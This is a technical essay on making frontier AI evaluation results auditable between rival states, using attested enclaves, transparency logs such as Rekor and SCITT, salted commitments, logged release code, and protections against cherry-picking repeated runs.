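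The institute could exploit these settings without lying. To favour State A, it could choose a harness that discards the model's reasoning after every action, then report a true score of 12. The entry should therefore list the settings in words wherever possible, so that State C can see what kind of test it was. A hash would only show that the institute had fixed the settings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* adds a useful check for prompts, in which an enclave hashes the complete input that the model receives, including instructions that outsiders never see, so nobody can add a line and deny it afterwards.

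### How Attestable Audits produces a result

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system that comes close to producing such an entry. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and data. In the running example, the test then goes like this:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and makes a fresh pair of keys. It publishes an attestation that covers both the image and the public key.
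2. The laboratory and the institute check the attestation against the image they approved.
3. The laboratory uses the public key to send in its model in encrypted form, and the institute sends in its test code and tasks in the same way.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the code from either side from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
5. The test code produces one overall result.
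6. The enclave hashes the model and the test, publishes the result and an attestation to a transparency log, and shuts down.

Before the test, if the model is too large for the enclave, another enclave compresses it and publishes an attestation that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.

In the last part of the design, the model runs in an enclave that first fetches the attestations from the log and stops if the hash of the model it has received doesn't match. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the model, the question and the test result. If State A's laboratory served its model this way, a hospital in State C could check that it was using the model the institute had tested. This is useful because State C can't hash the weights of a model it reaches only over the internet.

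In the published protocol's text, the final attestation binds the model and the test to the result, but the pseudocode gives the hardware only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result separately. If someone followed the pseudocode, whoever passed the output to the log could change the result from 31 to 12 and the attestation would still verify. The grant-scoring design avoids this problem because its enclave signs the whole bundle, including the output, with a key it made for that session.

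Schnabl and colleagues also leave out protection against replay, in which someone resubmits an old attestation as if it were new. Including the registration number in the attested data would help, because the attestation would then match only one announced test.

#### The prototype and its costs

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model by Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These had no graphics processor (GPU), so the model had to run on four cores of an ordinary processor, and the team compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with the uncompressed model on a GPU:

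| | In the enclave | On a GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries (maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The extra cost that Schnabl and colleagues report, 21.7 times that of a GPU, is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles it, so the attested run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Speed would be a bigger problem for the institute. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, and a single hard hacking task can use more. Schnabl's team expects enclaves that include a GPU to bring the extra cost down to perhaps five times.

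The entry should include the scoring rule because the rule affects the score. The multiple-choice score of 51.4% counts unreadable answers as wrong. Excluding them raises the score to 57.4% for the same model and answers.

Compression matters more for a test of dangerous abilities than for an ordinary benchmark. The compressed model did worse on the multiple-choice questions, although its smaller context size may explain part of the difference. In the hacking test, a low score favors the laboratory, so testing a compressed copy could allow a dangerous model to pass. The attestation linking the two versions proves that one came from the other, but it doesn't prove that they are equally capable. State C should want a test of the version the laboratory will release.

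The system also requires everyone to trust the company that makes the enclave, which in the prototype is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in several makers' enclaves and letting each reader decide which attestation to believe. Rival states might like that, since each could insist on hardware it trusts. But every enclave would then have to hold the model and the tasks, and a flaw in any one could leak them.

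### Atlas and the model's history

An evaluation entry describes a model at one point in its development. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system built at Intel, is designed to record the rest, from data preparation to deployment. It hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage. An enclave signs a record of each stage, and each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. A reader can follow these hashes back from a finished model to its training data.

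The part of the chain that records what happens after the test would be the most useful to State C. If the laboratory trains the model further before release, the weights change and no longer match the hash in the institute's entry. From the hashes alone, State C could tell only that the tested and released models differ. A record in the style of Atlas could show whether the released model is the tested one plus a week of training on medical text, or a different model altogether.

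In preliminary tests, Spoczynski and colleagues found that Atlas added less than 8% to training time. They tested it only on fine-tuning small language models, where a short round of extra training adapts an existing model. A frontier laboratory would need it to work across thousands of chips. The researchers also assume that the log's operator is honest, so rival states would have to add their own protection against a dishonest one.

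### Logging the result in Rekor

Once the institute has a signed statement, it needs a format for the log. Rekor is the log of Sigstore, an open-source project that helps programmers sign software and users check the signatures. Anyone can use the public instance, and Sigstore's *Rekor* explains that organisations can also run their own copy.

Rekor v2 accepts only two types of entry, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. A hashedrekord entry contains the hash of a file, a signature and the key or certificate needed to check it. A dsse entry is for attestations, Sigstore's term for signed statements about a piece of software. The name stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, a format that wraps a statement with one or more signatures. However, Sigstore's signing tool, Cosign, has logged attestations as hashedrekord entries instead since version 3.1.0, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

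Rekor version 2 stores a hash of the attestation, so the signer has to keep the statement itself somewhere else. That suits software, because a package and its attestation usually sit together in a public registry. But with evaluation results, the institute could log a score of 31 and later delete the statement from its website. The log would still show that the institute signed something, but State C could not read what it signed. If States A and B used Rekor, they would need a second archive for the statements, preferably with copies in several countries.

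Sigstore signatures usually rely on an identity instead of a permanent key. The institute's employee logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties the employee's email address to a new key. The signing tool discards the key after use, so the institute has no long-term key that could be stolen. State C checks which address signed the statement and which provider verified that address.

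But someone who takes over the employee's account can sign in the institute's name, which is why Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that being in the log does not make an entry trustworthy. The login provider could also impersonate the institute, and State B is unlikely to let an American company vouch for its official statements. State B could run its own login provider, or the institute could sign with its own key. State B may also want to use its national signature algorithm. Sigstore used to hard-code one algorithm in most of its software, but Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes work that lets users choose among several.

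When the institute uploads an entry, Rekor waits a few seconds to add it to the tree in a batch, then returns an inclusion proof. The institute must keep this proof with the statement, because Sigstore discourages ordinary users from requesting one from the log later. The signing tool saves the signature, certificate and proof in a single file called a bundle, which State C can check offline. Rekor version 2 no longer returns a signed timestamp, so the tool gets one from a separate service. Sigstore has also removed the old search index.

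The public instance will keep version 1 as its default for the foreseeable future. Sigstore explains that version 2 would require changes to the software that signs and checks entries, and that it may be better to wait because the move to quantum-resistant signatures will require more changes. A new log for evaluation results has no existing users, so it could start with version 2.

### Logging the result under SCITT

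The SCITT standard, published in June 2026, specifies formats and rules but does not provide software. The institute writes a signed statement with a header and a payload, and puts its result in the payload. The header must name the issuer and the subject (what the statement is about), and the signature covers both the header and the payload.

The subject field groups statements about one model. If the institute, State A's own testers and a university all use the same subject, State C can collect every result on that model, including results that disagree. An issuer that changes its mind should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. The standard does not require the new statement to identify the one it replaces, so evaluation results need their own correction field.

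Birkholz and colleagues hope readers can use the subject to check that they have seen every statement about an item. That works only if issuers name items consistently, and the issuer chooses the name. The institute could file the 12 under "model-1" and the 31 under "model-1-preview", and a reader who looked up "model-1" would miss the bad score. Using the hash of the weights as the subject would not help much, because the laboratory could change one weight and get a new hash. A better rule would fix the subject before the test, in the entry that announces the test.

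Before adding a statement, the operator must check its signature and apply a registration policy, which is a set of conditions for entry. The policy for evaluation results could require every field in the table above and reject any statement from an enclave whose measurement is not on an approved list. The policy is itself an entry in the log. The operator may change it at any time, but must apply the latest logged version and give auditors enough information to repeat the checks. If State A's operator rejected the institute's statement for a missing field, State B could look up whether the policy required that field on that day.

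The operator then issues a receipt, which the institute attaches to the statement in a part of the header that the signature does not cover. The institute can therefore add receipts from several logs without signing again. This fits the idea of two logs, one run by each state.

A SCITT statement carries one issuer's signature. If the laboratory wants to confirm the result, it can register its own matching statement under the same subject, or the institute can include the laboratory's signature in the payload.

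SCITT suits evaluation results better, mainly because of the subject field and the public policy, but Rekor already has working software that many programmers use. Anyone can use both by hashing a SCITT statement and logging it in Rekor as a hashedrekord entry. Rekor once had an entry type for COSE, the signature format that SCITT uses, but version 2 dropped it.

### What to publish and what to hide

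An entry stays public for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the log, so the institute has to decide in advance what to leave out. The settings and the scoring rule have to be public because State C needs them to interpret a score, and the measurement and attestation are useless if they are secret. The hash of the weights can also be public. The weights are too large and irregular for anyone to guess, so the hash reveals nothing about them except to someone who already has a copy.

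The institute may want to hide the tasks, because the laboratory could train its next model on them. It may also want to hide its prompts, which show how to get the most out of a model, and the transcripts, which may contain working attacks. Sometimes even the score is sensitive. Suppose another test, on biological weapons, gives a score from 0.0 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1. The two states might agree to announce only that the model stayed below the limit and to reveal the exact score a year later.

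A plain hash would not hide that score, because there are only 1,001 possible values to try. The release code therefore generates a salt, a random string of 32 bytes, and hashes the two together:

```
commitment = H(salt ‖ score)
```

Anyone guessing the score now also has to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The commitment still binds the institute to its score, as a plain hash would.

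Guessing can reveal what a plain hash hides, even when the secret looks complicated. Suppose the institute publishes the score of 12 and a plain hash of the list of tasks the model solved. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose 12 tasks out of 100. A fast graphics card can compute about ten billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in little more than a day. Settings are even easier to guess, since ARC Prize's table has only 12 combinations of harness and effort.

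The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise, the institute could commit to "31" and later claim that the "3" was the last character of the salt and the score was "1", since both versions give the hash function the same input. Each hidden field also needs its own salt, because if the prompts and the score shared one, revealing it for the prompts would let anyone test guesses at the score. The institute can reuse a salt when it tests two models on the same tasks, so that the matching commitments show readers that the tasks did not change.

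SCITT lets an issuer sign the hash of a payload that is too large or too sensitive to send to the operator, but the standard does not mention salts. It also relies on the operator to keep whatever the issuer submits confidential. If State A runs the log, the institute should therefore add the salts and hide its secrets before anything leaves the enclave.

### Opening a hidden value

To open a commitment, the institute publishes the value and the salt in a new entry that points to the old one. State C hashes the value and salt and compares the result with the commitment. A match proves that the institute committed to this value in the original entry.

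The institute could still cheat by logging a commitment to each of the 1,001 possible scores and, a year later, opening whichever one it liked. Any of these openings would verify. The registration number prevents this if the log accepts only one result for each announced test.

If everyone loses the salt, nobody can open the commitment. The institute may remember that the score was 47.3 but cannot prove it, and State C has proof only that some score existed. An institute that refuses to reveal the salt can claim to have lost it, and State C cannot tell whether that is true.

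The agreement should set a date for opening the score and say what happens if the score is still unopened after that date. The natural rule is to treat an unopened score as a failed test, since an issuer with a good result would normally want to show it. But State B may want State A's model off the market, and if only the institute held the salt, it could turn a pass into a fail by claiming to have lost the salt. The release code should therefore give the salt to both the institute and the laboratory, so that either can open the score.

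The institute can't give the laboratory the salt for the tasks, because the laboratory could use it to check guesses about them. The institute could instead split that salt into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and give one each to State A, State B and a neutral body. State A could not check guesses on its own, and the institute could not block the opening by losing its copy. The tasks also need a backup, because a salt is useless without the data it was hashed with. A neutral archive could hold an encrypted copy.

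### A sample entry

The institute's result might look like this as a SCITT statement. The hashes are invented and shortened, and a real entry would use a compact binary format.

```
HEADER
  issuer           evaluation.state-b.example
  subject          state-a-lab/model-1
  content type     evaluation result, version 1
  key              institute-key-7

PAYLOAD
  claimed date     3 March
  registration     entry 2
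  corrects         none
  model weights    4be1…90c7  (uncompressed, as planned for release)
  test code        a07d…3f12
  tasks            c95e…e801  (salted; 100 tasks)
  prompts          17fa…6b3d  (salted)
  other settings   maximum reasoning effort
                   reasoning kept between actions
                   command line, no internet access
                   1 attempt and 2 million tokens per task
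                   safety filters off
  scoring rule     solved = test code finds the task's secret
                   string in the model's answer
                   unreadable or unfinished = not solved
                   more than 20 solved = fail
  outcome          12 of 100 solved; pass
  solved tasks     e2b8…5d4c  (salted)
  opening date     3 March next year, for all salted fields
  measurement      83d6…b2f9
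  attestation      hardware's signature over the measurement
                   and a hash of the header and all fields above
  laboratory       signature over the same hash

SIGNATURE
  institute's signature over the header and payload

RECEIPT (attached after logging)
  log              log.state-a.example
  position         entry 3 of a tree with 7 entries
  proof            c, g, l
  signature        operator's signature over the root
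```

State C first checks the institute's signature, then computes the root from the three hashes in the receipt, as before. It checks the attestation against the hardware maker's public key and looks up the measurement, which the institute should have logged before the test. It needs separate evidence for the date.

State C can also see that the test was fairly demanding. The model kept its reasoning and ran at maximum effort without safety filters. But it had only one attempt at each task, so State C may reasonably wonder how many tasks it would have solved with ten attempts.

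Suppose the institute finds in April that its test code missed two correct answers. It registers a new statement with the same issuer and subject, an outcome of 14, and "entry 3" in the correction field. The original entry, with its outcome of 12, stays in the log. The following March, the institute opens the list of solved tasks, and State C can check whether it contains 12 tasks or 14.

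## Logging the release code before it runs

The sample entry gives the measurement of the enclave's software as 83d6…b2f9, but State C can't tell from a hash what the software does. It needs a public list that links each measurement to a program it can inspect. The list also has to keep every version, including any that the issuer might want to remove.

### What a changed version could do

Suppose States A and B read version 1 of the release code and agree that it reports every score correctly. Before the test, someone installs version 2, which adds a line that stops the program without output if the model solves more than 20 tasks. A third version might subtract 19 from any score above 20, turning a 31 into a 12. The hardware would sign attestations for all three versions.

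States A and B would notice the change if they compared the attestation with the version they had approved. State C approved no version, so it has nothing to compare the attestation with. If States A and B made the change together, only an outsider would have a reason to object. A list of approved measurements on the institute's website would not help much, because the institute could add version 2's measurement for one test and delete it the next day.

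Commercial cloud services have the same problem. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the company's system for private AI processing, gives the example of a new software version that accidentally starts recording sensitive data, which outside researchers would have no way to detect. *Transparency has value*, an engineer's blog post, imagines a component that moves from version 1.0 to 1.1 with no change in its security version number, and points out that without the source code, a user can't tell whether the update added something important or just kept the software current.

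### The procedure

1. States A and B agree on the source code. Each compiles it on its own machines and checks that both get the same measurement.
2. The institute logs the measurement with a hash of the source code and receives a receipt.
3. The institute publishes the source code and the binary, the compiled program that the machine runs, so that anyone can repeat step 1.
4. State A starts the enclave. The laboratory and the institute compare its attestation with the log, and send in the model and the tasks only if the measurements match.
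5. State C receives the result and looks up the measurement from its attestation in the log.
6. If the measurement is missing, or the log shows that the version was not in force, State C rejects the result even though every signature is valid.

Step 1 works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces an identical binary. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because the compiler writes the time or a folder name into the binary, or processes files in a different order on each machine. The two states therefore have to use the same version of every tool, set the clock to an agreed value and sort the files.

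They need to do this for the whole software image, because the measurement covers more than the release code. In Meta's system for WhatsApp, the hardware hashes the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the kernel's start-up settings and a small start-up program. The start-up program contains a hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it before going further. Changing any file in that system changes the hash, which changes the start-up program and therefore the measurement. A compiler that writes the date into a single file is enough to give States A and B different measurements.

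For software without reproducible builds, *Transparency has value* suggests that the developer publish the source code and the toolchain container, a package of the exact tools used to build the binary. This helps readers, but if State C runs those tools and gets a different hash, someone still has to vouch that the official binary came from the same source. States A and B could run the build in an enclave and log an attestation covering the hashes of the source and the binary. Reproducible builds are better for rivals because no one has to vouch for the binary.

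The entry for version 1 could be entry 0 of the example log:

```
  type              release code, version 1
  measurement       83d6…b2f9
  source code       5c19…d7a4
  build tools       e0f3…118b
  replaces          none
  reason            first version
  approved by       State A, State B
  in force          1 February to 31 July
```

The same log can hold both code and results. Birkholz and colleagues list build environments, release approvals, deployment records and patch logs among the statements that a SCITT log might contain.

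#### Making sure the entry came first

Entry 0 comes before the result in entry 3, but this doesn't prove that the institute logged the code before running it. The entries would be in the same order if the institute had run a secret version on 1 March, logged it on 2 March and logged the result on 3 March.

The laboratory and the institute can prevent this by withholding their inputs until they see a receipt for the code, as in step 4. That protects them from each other, but it doesn't protect State C if they are working together, so the release code should make the check as well. When it starts, it can get its own measurement from the hardware and a receipt from the machine's owner, and load a model only if the two match. The measurement has to come from the hardware because adding it to the code would change it. State C can read the source code to confirm that the check is there, and reject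 results from any logged version without it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The most developed system of this kind handles requests that are too demanding for Apple's phones and computers to process themselves. The device sends the request to a data-centre server, which Apple calls a node. The node has to decrypt the request to answer it, so the user needs some assurance that its software will not keep or leak the request.

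Apple keeps an append-only log of the measurements of all code that runs on the nodes. When a user makes a request, the load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, offers the user's device a group of nodes. The device checks each node's hardware certificate and compares its attested measurements with the releases in the log. It then encrypts the request's key so that only nodes that pass these checks can recover it. A node running unlogged software can receive the encrypted request but can't read it.

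The check then happens before the data leaves the device. The laboratory in Attestable Audits already checks the attestation before it sends its weights, so looking up the measurement in the log would be a small addition.

The log also makes it difficult for Apple to prepare a special version for one target, because a user's device accepts only versions in the log, where everyone else can see them. Apple also hides the user's identity from the load balancer, so the load balancer can't steer a particular person to a compromised node.

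A measurement is useful only if it covers everything that can run. Apple's nodes accept only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add more while the node is running. Apple also left out the remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and type commands. Only logs and metrics of a form specified in advance can leave the node. An evaluation enclave needs the same restrictions, because State C's careful reading of the release code is no protection if an administrator can log in and change the score.

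Settings can undo some of the benefit of logging the code. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, lists a chapter in Apple's current Security Guide on properties and files that can change a node's behaviour while it runs, and an appendix on which programs read these settings. If the limit of 20 tasks were a setting of this kind, someone could raise it to 40 without changing the measurement.

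#### What Apple publishes, and when

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Apple leaves two pieces of low-level start-up software unencrypted in these images, which it had not done for any earlier platform. It publishes source code for only some security-critical parts.

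An outsider can easily check whether Apple keeps this promise. Apple has broken it if a measurement has been in the log for 91 days and no published image matches it. During the first 90 days, though, the log shows only that a version exists, so Apple could run a harmful version for that long before anyone outside the company had a copy to examine.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools for examining the images on an Apple computer with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the binaries and start a release in a virtual machine. They can then send requests to a demonstration model, or modify the software to see how it responds. Apple had to adapt the kernel and the start-up process to run in the virtual machine, so researchers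 observe a slightly different system from the one whose measurement is in the log.

Apple also released the source code for the program that makes and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, and the filter that decides which log messages may leave a node. The licence limits how researchers can use the code. Apple offers its largest reward for finding flaws, up to $1 million, for an attack that lets someone run any code remotely with any privileges. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover, which would make the log useless.

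State C would benefit from a similar environment. It will never get State A's weights or the institute's tasks, but it could run the release code with a small open model and 100 tasks of its own. It could then check that the code reports a score of 31 when the model solves 31 tasks.

#### Running Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes. The new nodes use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, with a Google security chip. Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple's situation is fairly close to that of the two states, since it runs confidential work on a competitor's machines.

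Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, so that nobody can quietly add a tampered machine. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestations that depend on at least two separate hardware makers. State B could ask for both precautions.

Not all the protections were in place at launch. Apple said it would add them gradually during a preview period over the summer, and promised to publish all the binaries. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of the host software, which runs beneath the enclaves, so that outsiders could inspect it too.

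People still have to check the hardware. Apple photographs the components of its own nodes at high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the nodes reach the data centre. Apple (2026) also published an assurance report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covering May 2025 to April 2026, on the system that prepares nodes for service. A log can record the outcome of such checks, but State C has to trust whoever carried them out.

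### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp uses a similar system for AI features such as summaries of unread messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Meta archives a copy of each new artifact (its term for a program or file that affects security) and sends the hash to Cloudflare. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log with a time and returns a signature, which Meta stores with the artifact. Meta releases the artifact to researchers once any confidentiality agreement has ended.

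The log is simpler than the ones described so far. According to a footnote in the white paper, it has no Merkle tree, so readers don't get the short proofs that a tree provides. They have to trust Cloudflare to keep the list honestly, or save copies and compare them. Using an outside operator is still better than having a company keep its own list, because Meta can't add a version without Cloudflare's signature.

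Besides programs, Meta logs its AI models, the system prompts that instruct them and the thresholds for its integrity checks, each in its own section. Researchers Meta considers eligible can inspect the programs, but the models and system prompts stay private. For these, the log proves only that Meta committed to a particular file, as with the institute's salted tasks.

The operating system and the application have separate entries, so Meta can update one without the other. When a machine starts, a program in the operating system loads the application only if its hash and Cloudflare's signature are correct, much like the check proposed above for the release code. The machine must restart to load a different version, so nobody can show a user an attestation for one version and then switch to another.

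#### Expiry and revocation

An append-only log can't delete a faulty version, and the proof that the version is in the log will always verify. Meta deals with this by making every entry expire after a period that depends on how often it updates that kind of artifact. Meta releases a new operating system image every week, so an image's entry expires within weeks, while an AI model's entry lasts for months.

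If Meta has to withdraw a version sooner, it adds it to a revocation list of versions that users' devices must no longer accept. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare signs it. Each server has to include the list in its attestation, and the device refuses to connect if the server's software is on the list or the list is out of date.

The signature on each list lasts 24 hours. If Meta withdraws a version at noon, just after publishing a list that doesn't mention the withdrawal, a dishonest host could keep using that list until about noon the next day. A shorter lifetime would reduce this risk, but the service would then stop sooner if Cloudflare were unavailable.

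### Google's Private AI Compute and its review

Google launched its equivalent, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) reports that the company publishes hashes of its application binaries in a ledger before the binaries handle any user data.

The user's phone does not rely on that ledger the way an Apple device relies on Apple's. According to the security firm NCC Group, whose consultants spent 100 working days on the system at Google's expense, the phone encrypts its request with a public key included in its software. A Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers with a token from Borg Prime, Google's central system for managing its machines. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this protects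 users well against a dishonest employee. Google as an organisation could still bypass this protection by making Borg Prime issue a false token.

People who already trust Google with their email may accept that, but State B would not accept it if State A ran the equivalent of Borg Prime, because State B is worried about State A as a whole.

The consultants also tried to trace logged versions back to their source code, and several of the problems they found could affect a log of release code:

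- Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, so nobody could do an audit without Google's permission.
- The instructions did not explain how to check that the signing keys belonged to Google. An auditor who followed them would have accepted a signature made with any key.
- The example data skipped the check that an entry was in Rekor, so an auditor had to remember to do it by hand.
- Some programs might have depended on settings files that the log did not cover.
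- The recipe for identifying a set of keys joined three values with spaces before hashing them. The values "alice bob" and "charlie" therefore gave the same hash as "alice" and "bob charlie".

The last of these resembles the problem with salts of varying length, and Anderson and colleagues thought its impact was minimal. The missing key check matters more, because even a flawless log can mislead State C if State C doesn't know whose signatures to look for. States A and B should publish their keys and a program that runs every check, then ask someone who knows nothing about the system to try the program.

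Google told the consultants that it was still developing its audit method. It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations and confirm that they included only binaries Google had endorsed.

### How the three systems compare

| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the log | Apple | Cloudflare, for Meta | Google |
| What anyone can see | Measurements; binaries within 90 days; some source code | Hashes and the times of logging | Hashes of application binaries |
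| What only approved people can see | Live nodes in a research mode, planned for the Google machines | Programs, for eligible researchers | Source code and binaries, for auditors |
| Who enforces the check | The user's device | The WhatsApp app on the user's device | Google's own servers |

Apple publishes the most, and Meta is the only one of the three with an outside company running its log. Two rival states would want both extensive publication and an outside log operator. They would also want to avoid a weakness in all three systems: the company that runs the service also writes the software on the user's side. Apple could in principle send out an update that skips the log check, although researchers might notice. State C should write its own checking program or get one from a country it trusts. The program can be short because it only has to verify signatures and compare hashes.

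### Choices for rival states

#### Source code or binary

*Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) describes three ways to make enclave software open to scrutiny: open source code, reproducible builds, and signed statements from reviewers. The reviewers can be the developer, an outside firm, or the wider community. Google's first release relied mainly on an outside firm, while Apple gives binaries and part of the source to the community.

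The enclave runs a binary, but finding a hidden fault in a binary takes specialists and a lot of time. Source code is much easier to read, and a reproducible build lets State C check that it matches the binary. States A and B have little reason to keep the release code's source secret, because the weights and the tasks enter the enclave as data. Publishing the source could help an attacker find flaws, but the laboratory and the institute, which have the most to gain from an attack, will already have read it.

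The software underneath is harder to open to inspection because GPU makers do not normally publish their firmware. Meta, for instance, checks its GPUs against a list of correct measurements that NVIDIA supplies. State C would have to accept a similar list, and the log entry should identify which list.

Publishing more may also help persuade people who will never read any code. A survey in *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* found that people felt more comfortable sharing personal data when a system was more transparent. Some respondents also misunderstood what transparency meant, so a minister in State C might take the existence of a log as proof that the code is safe.

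#### Before or after use

Apple's 90-day limit would be too long for an evaluation. If the institute logged new release code on 1 March, it could keep the code private until 30 May. The laboratory releases its model on 10 March, so hospitals in State C would have to wait more than eleven weeks for the code or rely on a score from a program that nobody outside the agreement had seen.

Apple updates a service that people use all day, but the institute runs only a few tests a year, so it could easily publish the code 30 days before first using it. State C and independent researchers would then have a month to find problems, and the two states could fix them before the test.

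#### Emergency patches

A fixed waiting period causes trouble when someone discovers a serious flaw. Publishing the repaired code at once would show attackers what was wrong with the old version, which other machines may still be running. For this reason, chip makers and software companies often tell customers about a flaw in confidence. Meta applies such fixes as soon as possible and publishes them when the confidentiality agreement allows, typically within 90 days but sometimes later.

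The two states' simplest option is to stop testing until the repaired code is public. If a test can't wait, the institute could log the new measurement immediately and let inspectors from both states read the code in private. State C would treat any result as provisional. When the institute publishes the source code, State C can compile it and compare its measurement with the one in the log. If the measurements differ, or if the patch changes how the program counts scores, State C should discard the result.

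The agreement needs a deadline for this publication, with no extensions. Otherwise the institute could call every awkward change an emergency.

#### Withdrawing a faulty version

Meta's revocation list stops devices from connecting to faulty software in future, but governments may rely on an evaluation result for years after the program that produced it has stopped running. So when the institute withdraws a version, it also has to say what happens to the results that version already produced.

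Whether results from withdrawn release code still count depends on the fault. If version 1 could miscount the solved tasks, its scores are unreliable and the institute should repeat the tests. If it let the laboratory see the tasks after the run had finished, the score of 12 still stands, but the institute can't use those tasks again. The withdrawal entry should therefore describe the fault, give the dates and measurements it affects, and list the results that no longer count.

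The two states also have to agree on who can withdraw a version. If the institute could do it alone, State B could cancel a pass it disliked by claiming to have found a flaw. If both states had to agree, State A could protect a version that gave its models generous scores. A reasonable compromise would let either state suspend a version for future tests, but require a demonstration of the flaw before cancelling earlier results. With the code public, State C could repeat the demonstration itself.

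Expiry dates limit how long a flawed version of the release code stays in use if nobody admits the flaw. They also reduce the number of versions in force at any time. If versions 1, 2 and 3 were all valid, the institute could pick the one whose mistakes suited it. The agreement should allow only one version at a time, or make the institute name the version when it announces the test.

State C has to check for withdrawals every time it relies on a result, because a file that it verified in March will still verify in June even if the institute has withdrawn the code in between. Meta needs a compact list because millions of phones check it constantly, but State C could download the latest part of the log and search it for the measurement.

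### Flaws that logging leaves in place

A version of the release code can be in the log, match its source code and still be faulty. States A and B might both overlook a mistake, or one of them might plant a fault that looks like a mistake. The laboratory could also attack the release code through the data it supplies, since some common file formats for AI models can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. The attestation would still look normal because the hardware measured the release code before the file arrived. Meta uses a format that avoids this risk, and the release code should accept only that format.

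Publication lets outsiders look for such flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. Researchers have good reasons to study Apple's software, because Apple offers large rewards and the software protects many users' data. Few people may care about a program that two governments run four times a year. States A and B could pay for reviews, but the reviewers they pay may be reluctant to embarrass them, so State C would do better to arrange its own reviews with other third states.

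Nor does the log protect against a stolen attestation key, because whoever holds one can sign false attestations that name a properly logged version.

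## Making withheld results visible

Even if the release code works perfectly, the institute can run the test three times and log only the result of 12, and the log's proofs won't show that the other two results are missing. State C can notice a missing result only if it had a reason to expect that result.

There are four ways to create that expectation. The institute can announce each test in the log before starting it, the enclave can number its runs, the release code can withhold a score until the log has accepted it, and the agreement can require an entry for every failed run. Each method has a loophole, but combining them closes some of the loopholes.

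### What picking the best run does to a score

A model's score varies from run to run, partly because most models choose their words with some randomness. Suppose *n* runs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of the *n* scores is then, on average,

```
μ + c(n) · σ,   where   c(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx
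```

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The formula weights each x by the likelihood that one of the *n* runs lands there and the other *n* − 1 land below it. For ten runs, c is 1.54, so the highest score lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean even though the runs differ only by chance. The lowest score lies equally far below the mean, and in the hacking test the laboratory wants a low score.

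Suppose the model solves 24 tasks on average, which is a fail, with a standard deviation of 4:

| Runs | Lowest score, on average | Chance that at least one run passes (20 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 19% |
| 2 | 21.7 | 35% |
| 3 | 20.6 | 47% |
| 5 | 19.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 17.8 | 88% |
| 20 | 16.5 | 99% |

An institute that wanted to help State A would therefore only need to repeat the evaluation until a result favored State A. It would probably need fewer runs if it also varied the prompts or the harness between them.

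### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who type a question and choose the better of two answers from unnamed models. Singh, Nan and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some developers tested many versions there in private and published only the one they preferred. The researchers collected about 5,800 of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025. They found 27 unnamed models from Meta in March alone, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

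Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. To measure the effect, they submitted one Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulates the effect, but its figures conflict. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

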